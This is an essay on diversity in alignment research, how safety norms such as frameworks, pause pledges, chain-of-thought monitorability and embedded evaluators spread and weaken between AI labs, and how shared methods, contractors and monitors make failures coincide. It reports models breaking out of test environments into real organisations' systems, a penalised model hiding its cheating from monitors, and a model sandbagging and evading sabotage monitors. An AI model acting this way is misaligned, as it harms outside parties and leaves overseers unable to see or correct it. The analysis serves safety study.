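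Some labs hope to use AI systems as alignment researchers, which could make up for a late start. But people would still have to judge whether those systems' ideas were any good.

Moving 25 of the more than 500 people working on iterative alignment to the two multi-agent agendas would shrink the first group by less than 5% and at least double the second. The main difficulty is that people aren't interchangeable. An engineer who excels at training models may be a poor game theorist, so it might be better to recruit new people than to move existing ones.

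### What alignment researchers think

Researchers may know better than outsiders what their field is missing, but it is hard to find out what they think as a group. The most relevant attempt is *AE Studio's survey for alignment researchers*, an anonymous questionnaire about their technical views and the state of the field. AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment team, offered to donate to alignment organisations in return for researchers' participation. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 researchers took part.

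That is a useful number of people in a small field, but they chose to take part, which can skew the results. Suppose 30% of researchers think the field neglects important approaches. If 20% of them answer a survey and 9% of the others do, they will make up 49% of the respondents. AE Studio also has a stake in the question, because it looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. Arb Research estimates that 15 people there do this work.

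Even a representative survey couldn't show which agendas deserve more people. If 100 researchers all want a broader field, but each wants more work on a different idea, their agreement gives a funder little guidance. The funder would learn more by asking each respondent how they would divide the next 100 researchers among the agendas, and what result within two years would change their mind.

Researchers who have worked separately for years can also come to agree. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, wrote that he had felt researchers' views drifting apart for most of a decade, but that in the spring of 2025 discussions with his usual colleagues began to feel as if they had "arrived at a shared space". Agreement after varied exploration is better evidence that a view is right than agreement at the start, though people who talk regularly may just be influencing one another.

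### Who pays for the alternatives

Several outside funders support work that companies have little reason to do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports multi-agent research, and the Astera Institute supports Byrnes's work on the brain. The UK's AI Security Institute pays for research on proving that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power.

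Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds the widest range of agendas. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. An equal split would give each area about $1.9 million, enough to pay six researchers $300,000 each for a year. Adding six researchers would make little difference to iterative alignment, but it could greatly expand an agenda that has only ten people.

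Companies fund some of the alternatives too. DeepMind supports both of the main multi-agent agendas, and Google pays for research on debate. The divide between company and outside funding is therefore less sharp than it appears from paper counts.

Delaney and colleagues argue that funders should consider what companies are likely to do anyway, so that they don't duplicate it. This is hard to predict, as the mistaken forecast about model organisms shows. Their argument also raises a problem for AE Studio's approach, which favours ideas that make models both safer and more capable. Companies are more likely to adopt such ideas, but for the same reason they are more likely to discover and pay for them without help.

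Funding is also concentrated. The review covers roughly 70 agendas and lists Coefficient Giving, which also paid for the review, as a funder of more than 20. Coefficient Giving has supported conflicting approaches, so it has probably made the field more varied. But researchers on many small agendas have few other places to apply for funding. If Coefficient Giving's staff lose interest in one of these agendas, its researchers may have to join a lab and work on the same methods as everyone else.

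## How safety norms spread between labs, and how they weaken

Labs may benefit from having similar safety practices even if they lose from doing similar research. Trying different approaches makes a discovery more likely, since only one lab has to succeed, but one lab's failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and a better practice would cut that to 2%. The chance of at least one accident that year would be 41% if no lab adopted the practice, 36% if one did, and 10% if all five did.

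The best argument for a shared culture is that researchers who know one another and often change employers can spread a good practice through the industry in months, while a law may take years. But a safety promise can weaken as it spreads, and a respected lab that drops one can make it easier for other labs to do the same.

### Pressure, imitation and professional training

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three ways organisations in the same field become similar, a process it calls institutional isomorphism. Governments and others on whom an organisation depends can pressure it to conform. An organisation that doesn't know what works can imitate one that seems successful. People with the same professional training and networks bring the same idea of good practice to each employer. DiMaggio and Powell warned that all of this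 can happen without any evidence that it makes the organisations work better.

AI labs are subject to all three pressures. They face new laws and lawsuits, and they depend on governments for permission to build and sell. Nobody knows how to align a model much more capable than people, so copying a respected rival is an easy way to look responsible. DiMaggio and Powell also identified hiring within an industry as a way norms spread, and AI labs often hire from one another. Amodei, for example, worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

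Hiring can also spread norms to companies that lose recruits to a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few do, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". His claim is plausible, given that many more engineers have left OpenAI for Anthropic than the other way round, but he has an obvious interest in making it and gives no examples that outsiders can check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

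The timing of adoption is some evidence of why labs adopt a norm. If personal ties matter most, labs that share people should adopt it first, before anyone requires it. If outside pressure matters most, adoption should cluster around summits, laws and scandals, and should include companies with few ties to the rest.

### Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea in 2023. At the time, METR was still part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Both he and METR's head, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI.

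Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, developed by a team under Aleksander Madry. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe introduced Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, around a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

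The three labs with the closest ties did move first, but they were also under outside pressure. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and DeepMind published days before the Seoul summit, timing that is hard to attribute to friendship between researchers. For companies with weaker ties to this group, the Paris deadline is the more likely cause. METR counted twelve policies, so at least four of the original signatories seem not to have published one by then.

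The law has since begun to enforce some of these norms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework every year, according to AESOP Academy (2026). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. The labs helped to bring this about. Anthropic backed SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, as The Decoder reported, and Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. A company that already pays for a practice has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. Ties and regulation can therefore both help explain how the norm spread, since researchers wrote it and legislators later borrowed it.

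Adopting safety frameworks has changed some of what labs do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters to block help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. When GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, the company isolated the model more strictly and ran an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI might have done some of this anyway, but under its framework it at least had to say publicly that the model had crossed a threshold.

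In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model got into external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI seems to have paused the run more because of the incident than because of any limit it had written down beforehand.

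### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

In July 2025 about 40 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in which they called the chance to monitor a model's written reasoning "fragile" and asked developers to track how readable that reasoning remained. The lead authors were Tomek Korbak, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Their co-authors included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, as Gizmodo noted.

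Training can easily make a model's chain of thought misleading. Suppose a coding model cheats on 10% of its tasks and admits it in its chain of thought nine times out of ten. A monitor will flag 9% of tasks. If developers then penalise every admission, the flagged share might fall to 1%, whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it. In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker found that a model penalised for its "bad thoughts" learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

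The remedy is to hide the chain of thought from whatever assigns the rewards. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show chains of thought to its automated graders during training.

Personal ties explain this norm better than they explain safety frameworks. No law in 2025 told labs to keep graders away from a model's reasoning, and an outsider would barely notice if a lab stopped doing so. Korbak, Balesni and their co-author Jasmine Wang later joined OpenAI, and they are the three researchers it fired in October 2026. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the company lost three people who had publicly argued for the practice.

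Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack quoted the model card as saying that Astra was less monitorable at most output lengths.

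These were mostly tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide. The company found no sign that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text, and rated it better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is reassuring only if the flags don't depend too heavily on what a model writes down.

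Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. This lets a model do more of its thinking without writing anything. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI didn't state in its published summary how much of the loss of monitorability came from the looping.

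This matters to every lab that relies on this kind of monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If part of that argument is that the lab would see the model planning to deceive it, that part fails once the model can plan without writing anything down, even if the lab carefully kept its graders away from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI still calls monitorability a core goal, but says the results underscore the need for other ways of auditing a model. A lab that gives up an efficient architecture to keep its model readable also loses that efficiency alone, while its rivals share the benefit of the norm. Labs adopted this norm partly by copying one another, and they could abandon it just as quickly in the same way.

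### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

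Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had different faults. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions meant to expose invented facts, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did, though o3 did well on many of the same tests.

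Testing by a rival is useful because a lab's own staff may bring the same blind spots to writing tests as they brought to building the model. But these models were all already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release, and neither company saw how the other had trained its models. The exercise was also a pilot between two labs whose senior researchers had often worked together. If such testing depends on goodwill, a lab can easily skip it in a year when the results might be embarrassing.

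### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab can see more than a rival with access to a finished model. Anthropic took a step toward this in October 2025, when it gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of a risk report. In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. He compared this to the way bank regulators place supervisors among a bank's own staff, and called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

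Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The two companies then carried out their promises differently.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October, with company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) noted that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

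OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Lab | Evaluator | Size or length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally |
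| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not stated | Models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter the people with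 the most to tell. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

Researchers' ties probably explain little of this. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for the plan that began with embedded evaluators, and by then both companies had disclosed incidents in which their models attacked real systems during tests. Both then signed the White House Accord, which committed them to independent auditors or evaluators. California sued OpenAI in the week of OpenAI's announcement, and ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but he noticed that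 its announcement cited the accord and omitted Altman's pledge. The accord requires less than the pledge, so OpenAI can say it has kept the promise it made in the accord.

Anthropic's example probably influenced the wording and speed of Altman's pledge. It had much less effect on the terms, which managers and lawyers settled two months later, when fewer people were watching.

The evaluators have already given the public new information. NPR reported that a recent METR assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development had alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. Nobody has yet shown that an embedded evaluator changed a decision to train or release a model. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but a mistake in its methods could mislead both.

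### The pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause didn't last. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the third version of the company's policy, in February 2026, abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz discussed Calvin's criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

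Anthropic's change makes some sense for a single company, because the world may be no safer if it stops while a less careful rival continues. But the condition works badly as a norm, because at most one company can have a significant lead. If five labs adopted the same rule, at least four would be free to continue at any moment, and all five would be if the race were close.

There is little evidence that other labs weakened their policies because Anthropic had. OpenAI moved first in one respect, revising its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change therefore looks more like a late concession to competition than the start of a trend, although it was more striking because Anthropic had made the clearest promise.

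The practice of writing a separate framework for legal compliance may have spread between labs and weakened safety norms in another way. Calvin also accused Anthropic of being the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker "compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. OpenAI also has a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, though it says its older framework remains the foundation and goes beyond what the law requires. If regulators and journalists come to judge labs only by the legal document, labs can cut back the voluntary one without anyone noticing.

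Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or time, including delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that the losses were substantial, but thought other considerations had forced several of the choices. OpenAI paused its largest training run in August 2026, more than a year after making its own rules more flexible, so its conduct doesn't closely follow its written promises either. A lab can pause without having pledged to, and a pledge doesn't guarantee a pause, but it does give employees and outsiders something definite to hold the company to. Staff who wanted Anthropic to stop even if other labs didn't now have less to cite.

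In November, four months after the employees' open letter on pacing AI research, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development, along with embedded evaluators and compulsory testing. A legal limit would bind the leading lab and its rivals at once, which no lab's own policy can do. Until one exists, each lab's willingness to stop depends largely on what it believes the others will do.

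## When labs share methods and AI assistants, their errors coincide

Labs that copy one another may fail together. Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and the chance of all four is 0.01% (0.1⁴). If the labs are so alike that they always fail together, both chances are 10%. Similarity therefore lowers the risk when one failure is enough for a disaster, and raises it when a disaster requires every lab's safeguards to fail.

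Real labs fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table is based on an assumed 5% chance of a fault that affects all four labs at once, plus enough separate risk to bring each lab's total to 10%.

| How the labs' failures are related | At least one lab fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 0.01% |
| Partly shared | 23% | 5% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Sharing half of the risk lowers the chance of at least one failure by about a third, but makes it 500 times as likely that all four labs fail. The average number of failures is 0.4 in every row, so similarity does not change the expected harm if each failure does the same damage whatever happens at the other labs.

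### The case for similar labs

The AI safety writer Cleo Nardo has argued that we are lucky that labs build AI in much the same way. They train transformers to predict text from the internet and offer the result to the public as a chatbot. If four labs used four different methods, they would face four risks instead of one. Safety researchers also have only one kind of system to study. Working out what happens inside AI systems would be much harder if some labs used symbolic AI and others used older kinds of neural network.

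Safety researchers could benefit greatly from labs sharing one method. Suppose that by all studying one method, they could cut its risk of failure from 10% to 4%, but that by splitting up to study four, they could cut the risk only to 8% each. If labs using the same method always fail together and different methods fail independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 4% with one method and 28% with four.

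Nardo drew some unusual conclusions from this, including that secrecy is a problem because it makes labs less alike. Nardo thought DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic but worried about it more, because its research was less like theirs. By the same reasoning, Google made the world safer when it moved people from other projects to Gemini, and investors in Ineffable Intelligence are making the world more dangerous.

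The argument is weaker for early research, when a failure does little harm. Labs that try four methods on a small scale can compare them and drop the dangerous ones, which they can't do if they all start with the same method. Variety becomes the liability Nardo describes only once systems are powerful enough for a single failure to be a disaster.

A shared method also doesn't guarantee that labs fail together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are built in similar ways, yet they showed different faults when the two companies tested each other's models. One lab can also leave a server open to the internet when the others don't, whatever architecture it uses. For ordinary mistakes, similar labs may therefore face a risk closer to the 34% than to the 10%, and still share the rarer faults that would leave no lab with a working safeguard.

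### One faulty test at four labs

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to take place in a simulation. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular, though the incidents looked like four companies separately losing control of their models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular had told the companies about the problem in late July and now described all the breaches as a single issue.

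In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explained that its engineers had invented a company name for one scenario without realising that it matched a real web domain. The test environment accidentally had internet access, and a few models mistook the real company for part of the exercise. Such incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

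Irregular has an interest in making the problem sound small. It traced the disclosures to one scenario, but *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet, all from the same outside partner. The weakness therefore probably went beyond one badly chosen name. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

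Sharing a contractor has the same mixed effects as sharing a method. If each lab had hired a different contractor, and each contractor had a 10% chance of making such a mistake, at least one lab would have been more likely to be affected, but all four would rarely have been affected together. With one contractor, a single repair also protected every lab. Sharing a contractor would be much worse if a test failed to detect a dangerous ability, because one oversight at Irregular could let dangerous models through at all four labs.

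The labs may also have shared the assumption that they could trust a contractor's test environment to be sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Google seems not to have known about its May incidents until Irregular contacted it in late July. This suggests that the labs commonly trusted the contractor too much, but only similar accounts from the other three companies could confirm it.

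Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why one of them carried on after noticing that its target was probably real. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that this model was Claude Opus 4.7, and that an internal Anthropic model stopped when it concluded that the system it had entered was real. The two models were working on different exercises, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that models from one company don't always fail together.

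In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed two alignment faults: the models may have explained away evidence that they were online, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Similar behaviour has appeared without Irregular's mistake. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Pardesi and Dey (2026) noted in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's system found its own way onto the internet. Shared training methods might explain these cases, which a shared contractor can't.

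Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that reward cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released misbehaved as much. Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its real training that spring for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. If other labs' environments have similar faults, their models could become reckless in the same way, even if the labs share no contractors or employees. This explanation is plausible, but so far only one company's simulations support it.

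### When models make the same mistakes

Anthropic now asks outside testers to use several layers of protection. One is a monitor that watches the tested model as it works, and the monitor can be an AI model too. Labs also use AI models to grade answers and check other models' written reasoning. Each extra check is most useful if it catches errors the others miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how far two models' mistakes coincide. It builds on a simpler measure:

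k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two monitors each judge 90% of actions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Now suppose both are wrong about the same 5% of actions. They then agree 90% of the time, so k is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, and they are both wrong about the same action five times as often as they would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel and colleagues' version of k also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each answer.

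Researchers compared the mistakes of 130 models that had answered two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by ability and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty didn't explain much of it.

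A preliminary check suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied. One possible reason is that models with different architectures still learn from much the same text. If so, the transformer contributes less to shared errors than Nardo assumes, and a lab that wants an independent check may need different training data as well as a different architecture.

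Shared mistakes also distort how models grade each other. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so a lab can't remove it just by choosing a judge from another company.

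Differences between models can also help with training. In another experiment, larger models learned from examples labelled by small models. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with the biggest gains on tasks where the small and large models initially made different mistakes. This matters for alignment because people hope to use weaker but trusted models to supervise stronger ones, and a stronger model learns less from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes.

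Safeguards that look different can also be alike. Developers proposed "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues cite later research that found the two methods work in similar ways. A lab that relies on both as independent safeguards may be much less protected than it thinks.

These findings come from openly available models much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the main comparison used only multiple-choice questions. Similarity was also correlated with biased judgement and smaller training gains, but it wasn't shown to cause them, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others while keeping it equally capable. But labs could repeat the measurement on their current models quite easily, since it needs only the models' answers.

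### Thousands of agents, few independent opinions

Shared errors matter more as AI does more of the research. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

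Human researchers also rely on these models in work they lead themselves. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence about productivity, but it suggests that many researchers now consult the same assistant.

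Thirty thousand copies of one model are very different from 30,000 researchers, because the copies are likely to make similar errors. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + r(n − 1)) independent ones. If a lab asks 30,000 copies how much a new training method will help, and r is 0.1, their average is only as accurate as that of about ten independent estimates. Even if r is 0.01, the equivalent number is only about 100. Nobody has published the true correlation for research judgements.

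Shared errors matter little when AI agents are fixing 30,000 separate bugs, but they matter a great deal when the agents are choosing which experiments to run, because their agreement could look like overwhelming support. People at Anthropic still supervise this work, but a researcher who asks ten agents for a second opinion may get the same one from all of them.

Checking the agents' work has the same problem. Mint reported that Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000. If the automated reviewers make the same mistakes as the agents, people may never see the cases that most need their attention.

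Shared assistants won't necessarily make rival labs identical. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the company had redacted much of METR's report partly because explaining the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. Labs also use different models for their own research. But if the trend in Goel and colleagues' data continues, those models will make increasingly similar mistakes, even if the labs exchange no people or methods.

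### Whether AI narrows the search for ideas

The broadest evidence comes from outside AI labs. In a *Nature* study of 41.3 million research papers, the sociologist James Evans and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% drop in the range of topics studied and a 22% drop in engagement between scientists.

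Evans and colleagues think this happens because AI users move to areas with plenty of data, where the tools can show measurable progress. Many people then work on a popular topic without responding much to one another's papers, so more of their work overlaps. Individual scientists can benefit even if science as a whole explores less, just as Banerjee's diners each choose sensibly but still fill the worse restaurant.

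The drop in topics is small, and scientists in data-rich fields may simply be more likely to take up AI. The study also covers scientists using AI tools across many fields, not a company running thousands of research agents. Still, AI labs have the conditions that Evans and colleagues describe, with abundant data and clear scores. An agent can show by the end of the day that it has improved a benchmark score, but showing that it has found a good replacement for the benchmark takes longer.

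A lab can get more distinct ideas from the same agents by coordinating them. Suppose each agent proposes the most obvious idea half the time and otherwise picks at random from 50 less obvious ones. If 100 agents work separately, about 50 will propose the obvious idea, and the group will produce only about 33 different ideas. If each agent can see what the others have chosen and has to choose something else, 51 agents are enough to cover all 51 ideas.

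Companies can do this more easily with agents than with people, because they can record everything their agents try, including the failures. They can also have an agent keep working on an unfashionable idea without harming anyone's career.

Coordination can't produce a 52nd idea that the model would never generate. For that, a lab would need people with other training, models with different blind spots, or new observations. Evans and colleagues favour new observations. They want AI systems that help scientists gather data from neglected areas, and rewards for researchers who work where data is scarce. They also point out that a model good at predicting likely results should be good at recognising surprising ones. A lab could therefore ask its agents to report the experiments whose results they predicted worst, and have people investigate some of them.

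The lab also has to protect some work from its agents' collective judgement. It could reserve a tenth of its agents' computing power for ideas that its model rates poorly, and choose among them partly at random. Most of those experiments would fail, but they would show how often the model's low ratings are wrong. The lab can't learn this if it runs only the experiments the model recommends.
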